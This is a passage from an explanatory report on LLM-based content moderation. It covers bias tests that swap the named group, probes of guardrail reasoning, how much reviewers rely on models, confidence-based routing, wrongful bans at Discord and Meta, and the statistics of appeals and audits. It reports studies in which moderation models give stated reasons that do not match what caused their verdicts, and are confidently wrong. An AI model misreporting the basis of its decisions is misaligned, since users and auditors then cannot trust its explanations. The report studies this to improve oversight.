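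### The same sentence about a different group

The best evidence on moderation comes from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). Wang and Song filled 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a test suite for hate-speech detection, with the names of seven groups, such as women, Muslims and trans people. Four models from Chinese developers judged every sentence and gave a reason. All four averaged at least 95% accuracy over hateful and harmless sentences.

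The model Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about the other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful, saying it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual", but classified the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Its stated reasons differed in this way in 22 of the 30 templates where it missed the version about women.

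The two versions of the sentence differ only in the group's name. Both address one person, so that fact can't explain the different verdicts. Treating the versions differently may be defensible, because "that woman" is an ordinary way to refer to someone, while "that trans person" draws attention to group membership. But the models' stated reasons don't include that distinction. Wang and Song treat the reasons as stated criteria and don't assume that they caused the verdicts.

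They then added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap for women fell only from 8.3 to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance. The definition doesn't list immigrants, and Hy4 now missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before. Its stated reason was that the definition didn't include immigrants. That reason was probably faithful, since the verdicts changed when the definition was added. So the same model can give faithful reasons for some verdicts and unfaithful ones for others.

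The templates are artificial, and models from other developers may behave differently. But any platform can use the method, because it requires only a list of sentences and a list of groups.

In *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are consistent with the reasons they give. Four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters first judged whether texts were toxic and listed their reasons. The researchers then asked each model whether its list was sufficient, and whether each reason would be sufficient alone. Llama 3.3 70B rated its full list sufficient more than 90% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so for about 40–60% of the texts, yet added further reasons at least 80% of the time. The two weakest models often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

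All four models did poorly when asked about single reasons. Mothilal and colleagues assume that any one reason should be enough to make a text toxic, which is debatable, since many platforms allow profanity unless it targets someone. A model can also be consistent without being faithful, by repeating the same false reason every time. Still, a reason that the model abandons when asked about it again is a poor basis for an appeal.

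### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular piece of information from the numbers a model computes while it works. If a probe can read the verdict before the model has written its reasoning, the reasoning may be a justification for a decision already made.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) applied this idea to a model that screens chatbot conversations for harmful content. The task is close to moderation, although the categories of harm are fixed. Na trained a probe on the model's internal state at the moment of the verdict, then applied it to states from earlier in the reasoning. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end. When the model generated its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs.

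Na concludes that the model decides first and then justifies its decision. The results fit that account but don't prove it. Sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time, and even if the model leaned toward a verdict early, later reasoning might still have changed it. A more direct test would replace the reasoning with an argument for the opposite verdict and check whether the model's verdict changes.

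In Na's experiment, two copies of a small Llama model learned from the same data, one with written reasoning and one with verdicts only. Their F1 scores were 81.35% and 81.42%, so reasoning did not improve accuracy, though it took roughly 100 times as much computation. This may not hold for a long platform policy with many exceptions. In the counterspeech tests, for example, step-by-step reasoning substantially reduced errors.

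*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a model that reasons about both text and images. Generating the reasoning again changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. When writing the verdict, the model also gave almost no attention to the image, where "attention" means the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes at that step. This raises doubts about explanations that describe an image in detail, but the model could have used the image earlier, while writing its reasoning.

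Attribution methods score how much each word or image region contributed to the verdict, and software can display the scores as highlighting. They work best when the violation lies in particular words, but Mothilal and colleagues point out that much toxic language is implicit, so no single word conveys the meaning. In the pill-box post, highlighting "Colombia" would show that the word mattered but not what the model inferred from it.

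Developers can also train a model to identify its evidence. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) describes ARBITER, a model for screening chatbot content that outputs the phrases supporting its verdict. ARBITER's developers tested whether those phrases were faithful. Such phrases are easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning, because a platform can delete them and rerun the model to see whether the verdict changes.

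Probes and many attribution methods require access to the model's internal numbers. A platform that runs an open-weight model has this access, but one that rents a commercial model usually has to change the input and see whether the verdict changes.

### Whether reasons help reviewers

A model's stated reason can help a reviewer notice a detail or find the relevant rule, but it can also persuade the reviewer to accept a mistake. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controlled experiment with 308 people. Explanations made participants rely more on a model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

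Showing reviewers a model's reasons can lead them to uphold more of its correct flags and more of its wrong ones. Whether their decisions improve depends on which increase is larger. Suppose a model flags 100 posts, 60 of them correctly. Without reasons, reviewers uphold 80% of the correct flags and 20% of the wrong ones, so they decide 80 cases correctly (48 upheld and 32 overturned). With reasons, they uphold 90% of the correct flags and 40% of the wrong ones, so they decide 78 cases correctly (54 upheld and 24 overturned), and wrongful removals double from 8 to 16.

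A more recent study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found less harm. In its experiment, people accepted or rejected a model's fact-checking verdicts. They could open two passages of evidence, and some also saw an explanation. The explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to recognise explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Access to evidence may explain the difference between the two studies, although the tasks also differed. Neither study tested professional moderators, who decide many more cases and have less time for each.

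A wrong explanation can still be well written, so reviewers can't rely on poor writing to spot errors. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated a system's explanations of why texts were hateful. The system wrongly flagged more texts in Greek than in English or French, and the explanations it gave for these flags contained irrelevant or incorrect information. These explanations scored lower on content but were still acceptably fluent. Annotators also noted that explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was.

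It is therefore safer to show reviewers the post, the exact passage in question and the full text of the rule, and to make the model's reason optional. This also uses what models do well. Kath and colleagues cite work in which LLMs gave inconsistent final verdicts but were good at defining key terms and locating problematic passages.

### Justifying a decision and reporting its cause

*Content Moderation by LLM: From Accuracy to Legitimacy* (2024) argues that LLMs contribute more to moderation by explaining decisions than by making them more accurate. Platforms restrict people's speech without the constitutional or democratic authority of a state, so they need to show that their decisions deserve acceptance. In easy cases, users can expect correct, fast and transparent decisions, which cheaper tools often provide. In hard cases, reasonable people disagree about the correct answer, so legitimacy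 depends on a well-argued justification and a chance for users to take part.

According to the article, LLMs can help by separating hard cases from easy ones, explaining decisions, gathering context for reviewers and involving users. It cites evidence that users who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Part of its argument against using LLMs for accuracy is out of date, because that part relies on LLMs being expensive and slow, and TikTok's two-stage system has greatly reduced the cost. The argument about hard cases doesn't depend on cost or speed.

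Whether unfaithful explanations undermine this argument depends on what the explanations are for. An explanation can justify a decision by showing that it follows from the rules and the facts. Anyone can check a justification by reading the post and the rule, regardless of who wrote it or how the decision was made. An explanation can also report what caused the decision, and checking that requires experiments like those on the pill-box post. The article proposes having LLMs explain decisions made by older classifiers or human reviewers. Such explanations can be good justifications, but the LLM has no direct knowledge of what caused the decisions.

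For a single decision, it may be enough that the stated reason justifies it. If a dealer's post really offers controlled drugs for sale, the platform has a good reason to remove it, even if the model reacted to something else. The model's stated reason for removing the pill-box post misreports what caused the decision. It also fails to justify the removal, because the poster offered a pharmacy's phone number and no drugs, which a reviewer could discover without knowing anything about the model.

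Justifications are much less useful for judging whether a platform treats people equally. A model could remove drug advertisements by people born in Colombia and leave up identical ones by people born in Canada. Every removal would have a sound justification, and someone would have to compare the two groups to see the unfairness. Unfaithful reasons also mislead people who act on them. The user who wrote the pill-box post might delete the invitation and post again, only to have the new post removed too. An engineer might rewrite a drug rule that had little to do with the verdict.

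Users also need to know the rules in advance and see the platform apply them consistently. This is difficult if the model in effect applies the vast number of unwritten rules that Keydar and colleagues describe. When the platform cites the drug rule, users learn which rule it relies on, but not how the model will treat the next post.

People also give reasons that differ from their real ones, so it would be unfair to reject model explanations for this alone. Model explanations are also easier to test, because an engineer can submit the same post to a model hundreds of times with one detail changed, while a human moderator would remember the first version.

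The legitimacy argument therefore holds only if the platform checks explanations against the post and the rule, and offers them as justifications rather than as a record of how the model made its decision. A notice can identify the rule and the passage that broke it without claiming to describe what the model "considered", though it should leave out details that would help people evade moderation. Where the law requires a platform to give reasons, this wording also avoids a claim that the platform can't support.

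Testing causes takes more work, because running six versions of the pill-box post 20 times each requires 120 model calls. At that rate, testing 500 removals would take 60,000 calls. A platform could run these tests on a regular sample of removals and on disputed ones. If a verdict depends on something like the poster's birthplace, a person should judge the post without seeing that detail, and the platform should look for other removals with the same cause.

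## Human review and appeals when models decide first

When a model makes the first decision, human reviewers see only the cases that a rule or complaint sends to them. Even skilled reviewers can't correct mistakes in cases they never see.

### How a case reaches a reviewer

Suppose a model gives the photo of blue pills a 0.6 probability of breaking the drug rule. The platform automatically removes posts that score 0.95 or above, leaves up those below 0.20, and sends the rest to human reviewers, so a person reviews the photo. The thresholds determine how many posts people must review. If the platform halves its review staff, it has to send a narrower range of scores to review, let the queue grow, or give reviewers less time per case. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgment.

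Severity rules send a case to a person when a mistake would do great harm, however confident the model is. Meta's promise of human decisions on appeals over disabled accounts is one such rule. But a severity rule only helps once a person or system has recognised that a case is severe. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta reviewed neither threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and the company identified the threats only when those employees raised the matter a second time.

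In a random check, reviewers read a sample of posts regardless of the model's score. This is the only routine way to find a violation that the model confidently left up and no user reported. Appeals bring reviewers posts that the model confidently removed, but only if the affected user objects.

### What Google tried in 2024

*Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) is an early Google study of how to divide moderation between models and human reviewers. It used 50,000 English comments that the company's reviewers had already judged, 40,000 of which broke a rule on hate speech, harassment, violent extremism or election misinformation. Google's PaLM 2 model agreed with the reviewers on 90% to 99% of comments, depending on the policy.

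The study proposed five roles for the model:

- dismissing clearly harmless posts before they reach reviewers
- acting at once on clear violations
- deciding every case alone
- checking human verdicts and sending disagreements to more people
- pointing reviewers to the relevant words

Google tested the first role on a live queue of user reports, about 90% of which were unfounded. People still reviewed all 2,700 sampled items, so the team could see what the model would have missed. The model could have dismissed 41.5% of the queue while still sending reviewers 95.1% of the violations. Reviewers would have skipped about 1,120 items, about 13 of which broke a rule.

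In another trial, software highlighted the words that were important to the model's output. Reviewers' precision rose by 11 percentage points and their recall by 9, with no significant change in speed. The reviewers were volunteers, and the team compared their results only with those from the reviewers' previous two weeks, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

The model and the human reviewers disagreed on 7.4% of the comments. Researchers examined 400 of these disagreements and sided with the model in 34% to 49% of cases, depending on the policy, and with the reviewers in 43% to 52%. The rest lacked enough context to settle. Disagreement between a person and a model is therefore a good reason to seek a third opinion rather than assume that the model is wrong.

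PaLM 2 is long out of date. Its accuracy on election misinformation fell from 98% to 85% when the prompt covered four policies instead of one, whereas the newer models tested on Bluesky's posts did better with a fuller policy. Platforms using newer models still have to decide which cases to send to human reviewers.

### Confident mistakes

Models often report high confidence in wrong decisions, so a platform that reviews only uncertain cases will miss those errors. The model in the earlier example removed the harmless pill-box post in 19 of 20 runs, so its reported confidence would probably have been high too. Evasion makes this worse, because a well-disguised drug advertisement looks like an ordinary post, and the model may classify it as one with high confidence.

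The most direct recent test is *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), which gave six open-weight language models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu ranked each model's verdicts by confidence and calculated how many errors would remain if people reviewed the less confident half. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes that reviewers correct every error they see.

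| Model | Errors, all items | Errors, more confident half | Share of all errors that no reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 38% |

Confidence is useful, because the last column would show 50% for every model if confidence carried no information. But even if people read half of everything, which no large platform could afford, between a sixth and more than a third of the errors would remain. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and many of the items are requests to chatbots. Larger models probably do better, as the Qwen result suggests.

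A model's confidence also has to be well calibrated, meaning that the model is correct on 90% of the posts on which it is 90% confident. All six models were overconfident, and their average gaps between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 to 37 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst. It flagged 85% of harmless items, and its gap across all harmless items was 73 points.

A simple correction called temperature scaling reduces this gap. It divides the log-odds of the model's verdict by a constant *T*, chosen on labelled test items:

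log-odds after correction = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

With *T* = 3, a confidence of 99% becomes 82%, and 90% becomes 68%. Hu found that this reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. A platform can then set a threshold of 80% and expect verdicts at that confidence to be right about 80% of the time. But the correction doesn't change how posts rank by confidence, so confident mistakes stay near the top, and a platform that sends its least confident 10% to reviewers will send the same posts as before.

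Platforms can measure a model's confidence by the probability it assigns to its verdict, or by asking it to state its confidence as a number. Hu found that the stated numbers were better calibrated, but the probabilities were better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, which matters more for choosing cases to review. Some commercial reasoning models, including GPT-5.4-mini, don't provide these probabilities.

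### Learning which verdicts to doubt

A platform can train a second, much simpler model to predict when the moderation model is wrong, instead of relying on one confidence score. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) combined several signals, including the moderation model's probabilities and its stated confidence. They also let the moderation model answer that the evidence was insufficient or that the policy was unclear. A platform can send cases with insufficient evidence to a senior reviewer and cases with unclear policy to the people who write the rules.

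On one test set, GPT-4o-mini had made 150 errors in about 900 verdicts. The published scores imply these results:

| | Sent to reviewers | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple confidence rule | 331 | 117 | 33 |
| Learned router | 148 | 105 | 45 |

The router needed fewer than half as many reviews as the simple rule but missed 12 more errors. The simple rule is better only if catching one more error is worth doing more than about 15 extra reviews, which is plausible for a death threat and unlikely for a rude comment.

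Bachar and colleagues also report large dollar savings, but their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It excludes the error from the total for missed errors, then subtracts its cost again. They assume that a review costs about 64% as much as a missed error. With each error counted once, the router costs about 7% less than having no human review, and the simple rule costs 63% more.

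Videos were harder. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the moderator, a simple confidence rule sent only seven videos to reviewers, and the scores imply that it caught none of the 45 errors. The learned router sent 15 and caught about seven. Step-by-step reasoning made models more confident but did not make that confidence more accurate. This is consistent with the finding at Meta that probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 after models write out their reasoning.

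### When reviewers follow the machine

Human review helps only if the reviewer is willing to disagree with the model. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two forms of this bias, following wrong advice and overlooking problems the machine did not flag. A reviewer could make the first mistake by upholding a wrongful removal, and the second by approving a violating post because the model had flagged only a harmless phrase in it.

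The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The participants were not professional moderators, who may be more sceptical but also have quotas to meet. The finding about effort is easier to act on. If upholding a removal takes one click and overturning it requires a written explanation, the software encourages reviewers to agree with the model.

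One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's verdict, which *Trusting the Tool* says reduces over-reliance. The model's reasons should be hidden until then too, because fluent explanations make advice more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes. But hiding the verdict achieves little if reviewers know that the model flagged every post in the queue, so the platform also has to include posts that the model passed.

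The mixed queue also lets a platform measure how much reviewers defer to the model. The platform can show the model's verdict to a random half of the reviewers and compare decisions on the same posts. If reviewers uphold 95% of removals when they see the verdict and 80% when they don't, seeing it changes 15 decisions in every 100. Google's trial suggests that platforms can still highlight the relevant words. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make a verdict easy to check, as highlighting does.

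### Discord's bans of May to July 2026

Human review can also reach the right answer and have no effect. Between May and July 2026, the chat platform Discord wrongly banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless images. Discord's technology chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, attributed only about 200 of the bans to grid-like images, according to GMX, although press coverage focused on chessboards and Minecraft inventories.

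In a statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, Discord said its system flags uploads that resemble known harmful material, so it sometimes flags a harmless file. Discord said it meant to pause the user's uploads while an employee checked the image, but a bug banned the account instead and stopped the ban from ending automatically after the check.

Accounts of the incident differ on whether staff reviewed the images. OECD's *Discord AI Moderation Bug Wrongfully Bans Over 8,000 Users* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, says the images bypassed human review. Discord says staff always review flagged content. The company has an interest in saying so, but it knows its own system, and its explanation fits the pattern of bans that nobody lifted. Discord also says it has restored every affected account, but a user-written note on its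 post disputes this.

The cause was similarity matching and faulty account software, so the case is not evidence about the accuracy of foundation models. But in any moderation pipeline, accounts can stay restricted after a reviewer clears them. Discord's reviewers could have judged every image correctly while thousands of people remained locked out, and reviewer accuracy figures would not have shown the problem. A platform can guard against this by listing, every day, the accounts that reviewers have cleared but that are still restricted. The list should be empty, but at Discord it would have grown for two months.

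### Fewer reviewers at Meta

The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Meta wants AI to do more than 90% of the review work for some content formats by the end of the year. APC, a digital-rights network, says in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* that the 8,000 jobs Meta cut in May 2026 included staff from its integrity teams. It fears the effects will be worst in countries where weak moderation has already let online abuse turn into offline persecution.

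Meta employees described the results to the Guardian in November 2026. As Harrison Dupré relays their account, some "skeleton teams" have two-thirds or even half of their former staff. One employee tried to raise a problem with certain teams and found that they no longer existed. Employees said the AI systems handle nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said users now have more trouble getting a mistake corrected, even if they know someone at the company.

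Meta rejected the criticism. It said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and find 10% more violations, and that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose 90% of a platform's mistakes occur in its main languages. If those mistakes fall by 20% while mistakes in all other languages rise by 50%, the total still falls by 13%. The employees' account can't show how common the errors are, since unhappy staff see the cases that go wrong. It is better evidence about staffing and the process for corrections, which the employees know firsthand.

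### Bans that survived an appeal

Reports of wrongful bans at Meta predate the newer systems. In a 2025 case that Slashdot quotes from the BBC, a human moderator reportedly reviewed a man's ban in June and upheld it. Instagram restored his account at the end of July, apologised and said he had done nothing wrong. It banned him again hours after the BBC asked Meta about his experience.

Tina Peterson told ABC7 News that Meta banned her accounts over child sexual exploitation, although her son's linked account contained only cycling and ski-racing videos. Her appeal failed within 20 or 30 minutes, according to ABC7 News' *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*. Meta restored two other people's accounts after ABC7 News enquired.

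In March 2026, Camille Hanson lost the accounts she and her husband used to teach English, which had nearly a million followers. Meta cited fraud and deception, and rejected her appeal a week later. Notebookcheck's *Instagram*, which draws on reporting by the New York Times, says the company never told her which post was at fault. Hackers seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group that commemorates the end of slavery, and she then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She recovered them only after the Times intervened.

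The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) attributes these cases to AI deciding both bans and appeals. But Meta told the Times that its older tools had made all five bans the newspaper asked about, and according to Meta's documents, people make the final decision on such appeals. A rejection within minutes suggests automation, but a hurried person could also produce one. These cases therefore provide little evidence about the accuracy of Meta's new models. They are stronger evidence that its appeals process failed people with a good case, whether a person or AI judged the appeals.

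The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its account-ban case, and many described the same experience. It upheld that ban, because the threats against the journalist were severe, but used the case to set out principles for all platforms:

- Publish clear rules on when an account can be disabled.
- Tell users which rule they broke, and whether automation or a government request played a part.
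- Share information with other platforms about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
- Let users explain their appeal in writing, and give priority to human review in borderline cases.
- Report how many accounts were disabled, and under which rules.

The Board says that an appeal is not an effective review if it only runs the decision through the same automated process again. It considers this especially important for bans after a single violation, where one mistaken verdict is enough to lose the user their account. The principles are guidance rather than formal recommendations, so Meta has no duty to respond to them.

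### Why appeals are poor evidence of accuracy

A small number of successful appeals does not prove that a platform makes few mistakes. In a hypothetical example, a platform's model removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them wrongly. One in ten of the wronged users appeals, as does one in fifty of the others, which makes 200 justified appeals and 160 unjustified ones. If a person reviews the appeals and grants 80% of the justified ones and 5% of the unjustified ones, 168 succeed. If the same model reviews them and repeats 90% of its mistakes, only 20 of the justified appeals succeed.

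| | A person judges | The same model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong removals reversed | 160 | 20 |
| Correct removals reversed | 8 | 0 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 47% | 6% |
| Successful appeals, as a share of all removals | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Removals that were really wrong | 20% | 20% |

None of the four appeal rates is close to the real error rate of 20%. The rates look best for the model that repeats its own mistakes, and a platform could make them look even better by making appeals harder to find.

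People may not appeal because they don't understand the notice, have lost access to the account, or don't think a deleted comment is worth the trouble. Those who do appeal probably differ from those who don't. A business with a million followers will fight a ban, while someone writing in a second language may give up. Appeals by authors also don't help find missed violations, since no one appeals to have their own post taken down. Successful appeals are still useful because each one gives engineers a mistake to examine.

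### Comparing the remedies

We can compare ways of correcting mistakes on the same invented platform. We again assume that a person reverses 80% of the wrong removals they review and 5% of the correct ones. We also assume that a different model would repeat half of the first model's mistakes, and that 100 of the 10,000 removals would lead to a permanent ban, with 20% of those 100 wrong, the same share as among all removals.

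| Remedy | Human reviews | Wrong decisions corrected |
|---|---|---|
| A different model judges the 360 appeals | 0 | 100 |
| A person judges the 360 appeals | 360 | 160 |
| A person reviews 360 removals at random | 360 | 58 |
| A person must approve each of the 100 bans | 100 | 16 |

For the same effort, human review of appeals corrects almost three times as many mistakes as reviewing random removals, because a higher share of appealed removals are wrong. Random review is still worthwhile because it can correct mistakes for people who never appeal and lets the platform estimate its error rate, in this example to within about four percentage points. The estimate here would be correct, at 20%, only because the number of wrong removals that reviewers miss happens to equal the number of correct removals that they reverse. A platform should also sample the posts it leaves up, although this takes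 far more reading.

Sending an appeal to a different model is cheap and fast, and works much better than asking the same one again. Thomas and colleagues recommended in 2024 that appeals not go back to the model that made the decision. The second model helps less when the two models share more errors, and accurate models tend to share more of their errors. The second model works best as a first step that can reverse a removal immediately but can't reject the appeal, so that a person reviews every appeal in which both models decide against the user.

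Requiring a person to approve bans corrects the fewest mistakes of the options in the table, but it prevents them before anyone loses a business or a decade of messages, so it is the best use of scarce reviewers when penalties are severe and hard to undo. For dangerous accounts, the platform can suspend the account first and have a person confirm the permanent ban within about a day. The reviewer needs to see the posts, the account's history and any sign of hacking. A review with that information might have saved Rodney's accounts.

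In the European Union, the Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. According to Notebookcheck, the platform pays for this apart from a small fee, but the body's decision isn't binding. The German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints about platforms in 2025, most often because they had restricted accounts or content without properly explaining why. A user who doesn't know which post caused a ban has little to put in an appeal, whether a person or a model reads it.

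## How moderation models are audited, and what makes it hard

Appeals are a poor measure of how often a model is wrong, so an auditor needs a sample of decisions that doesn't depend on who complained. The auditor decides which error to count, draws the sample, has people judge it, compares results across groups and languages, and repeats the work when the system changes. Auditors of older classifiers took the same steps, but foundation models make nearly all of them harder.

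### Deciding what counts as an error

The same mistakes can look rare or common depending on what the auditor divides them by. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram, and at about one in ten of the posts Meta removed. Both figures can be correct because no system would consider removing most posts, such as holiday photos and small talk. The second figure is a better measure of how reliable a removal is. Even a small error rate can mean many mistakes, since people produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million. Neither figure includes missed violations.

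When the moderator is a model, the auditor also has to decide how to count posts where the model refused to answer or gave an unreadable reply. If the auditor leaves them out, a model that declines the hardest cases will look better than one that attempts them. The model may also give a different verdict on a second run, so the auditor should score the verdict that took effect. Even when the verdict is correct, the model can give a false reason for it, which only a separate faithfulness test would reveal.

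### Drawing the sample

Suppose an auditor expects that about 1% of a platform's removals are wrong and wants to estimate this share to within 0.2 percentage points. The number of removals to review is:

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the expected rate, *d* is the margin of error, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

n = 1.96² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.002² ≈ 9,500

The auditor would find about 95 wrongful removals in such a sample. Halving the margin of error to 0.1 points would take four times as many reviews, or about 38,000.

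Missed violations take more work to measure because they are rare. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) estimates that 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 were of prohibited nudity or sexual activity, so a random sample of 10,000 views would contain about seven or eight. For violations that people view even less often, Meta can estimate only an upper limit on prevalence. If a sample of *n* views contains no violations, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 10,000 clean views show only that the prevalence is probably below 0.03%.

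Pinterest reduces the work by sampling suspicious content more heavily, as described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. An item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A small constant added to the score gives even the safest-looking items some chance of selection. The software corrects for the uneven sampling by giving less weight to items it was more likely to pick.

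As a simplified example, suppose that 1,000 of a million views are of violations. The risk model gives high scores to 10,000 views, including 900 of the violations, and low scores to the other 990,000. A plain random sample of 2,000 views would contain about two violations. If the auditor instead samples 1,000 views at random from each group, the high-score half should contain about 90. Each of these counts for 10 views in the estimate, while any violation from the low-score half counts for 990. The margin of error is less than half that of the plain random sample.

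That gain depends on the risk model. If people disguise their posts so well that half of the violations get low scores, the estimate is still correct on average, but its margin of error is no better than with a plain random sample. Pinterest's staff likewise expect the confidence interval to widen, without biasing the result, if the risk score becomes less accurate. They watch for this by tracking the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted items that would give about the same precision.

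A random sample covers only what people posted in the period under review, so it can't replace adaptive attack tests.

### Obtaining reference labels

After auditors sample a moderation model's verdicts, someone has to decide which were right. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label a sample of the content the company acted on. Two people may review the same item, and a third decides if they disagree. This reduces careless mistakes but can't correct a misunderstanding the reviewers share or settle a disputed case such as a reclaimed slur.

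Labelling mistakes can greatly distort a low error rate. If 1% of removals are wrong, and labellers mistakenly call 1% of the correct removals wrong, the auditor will report an error rate of about 2%. Auditors can publish how often their labellers disagreed. They can also let labellers mark a case as undecidable, which is better than forcing an answer.

Platforms increasingly use LLMs to label the sample as well. At Pinterest this made labelling about 15 times faster than human review and cut the cost by more than 90%, which is why the company can measure prevalence every day. The effect of the model's mistakes follows from a short formula. If the true prevalence is *θ*, the labelling model recognises a share *r* of violations, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless content, then:

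measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

With *θ* = 0.1%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. False alarms do most of the damage because harmless content is a thousand times more common than violations. An auditor who knows both rates can reverse the calculation:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

The false-alarm rate, *f*, is hard to estimate precisely. By the sample-size formula above, estimating a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points requires human labels on about 96,000 harmless items, and an error of that size would still shift the corrected prevalence by about a fifth. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, and applies the correction only when *f* reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It launches a measurement only after comparing the model's results with the majority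 vote of three people. According to its staff, most of the model's false alarms are borderline posts, so an inflated figure still gives some information about what users see.

Using a model to label a similar model's verdicts is riskier. Suppose a model moderator wrongly removes 5% of the posts in a sample, and the labelling model repeats 60% of those mistakes. The auditor would see an error rate of 2%, plus any new mistakes the labelling model makes. Pinterest avoids the most direct form of this problem by using its enforcement models only to choose the sample, not to label it.

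Some measurements are two steps removed from human judgment. *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu and O'Sullivan, 2026) describes how Pinterest compares versions of its product without labelling new content for each comparison. The team calibrates a stand-in signal in advance against reference labels, which can come from an LLM following an expert-reviewed prompt. This makes frequent comparisons affordable. But if a product change alters how the stand-in relates to real violations, the calibration no longer holds, so someone has to keep checking it against fresh human labels.

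Public test sets can also overstate how well a foundation model handles new content, because the model may have seen the posts and their labels during training. Few developers publish enough about their training data for an outsider to rule this out. The best protection is to test the model on a sample of posts made after its training ended. A platform's own set of settled cases also becomes less useful over time, because engineers keep editing the prompt until the model passes. The auditor therefore needs some cases that the engineers have never seen.

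### Scoring groups and languages separately

A sample large enough to estimate the rate of wrongful removals across a whole platform is usually too small to estimate it for minority groups. If a language accounts for 1% of removals, the sample of 9,500 contains about 95 in that language. If one of those 95 was wrongful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly 6%. Estimating the rate to within 0.2 points in each of 50 languages would take 475,000 reviews by people who read those languages.

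An auditor can accept a wider margin of error, or sample extra removals from the smaller languages and correct for the oversampling in the total. With 50 languages tested at the usual 95% standard, about two or three will appear to differ from the average by chance, so the auditor should retest any language that stands out on new posts.

Dialect, ethnicity and religion are harder to audit for, because platforms often don't record them and guessing them would be intrusive. Auditors can instead swap the group's name in test sentences, as Wang and Song did, though the error rate on real posts could be quite different from the rate on these sentences.

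### Repeating the audit after changes

An audit describes the system that was running when the auditor drew the sample. When the moderation policy is given to the model as a prompt ("policy-as-prompt"), engineers may change the instructions every week, and a provider may update the model without notice. An auditor who takes six months to report could be describing a system that is no longer in use.

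To connect a verdict with the system that produced it, the platform has to record:

- the version of the written policy and the complete prompt
- the model, its version and its randomness setting
- everything the model received about the post and the account
- the model's reply, its score and the threshold
- the action that followed and any later reversal

Pinterest's measurement logs include the policy version, the prompt and the model behind each label. Without such logs, an auditor can find that a removal was wrong but not whether the prompt, the model or the threshold caused the error. The logs also contain personal data, so the platform has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

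Comparing two versions takes more cases than measuring one. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the error rates of the old and new systems, the number of cases needed for each system is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

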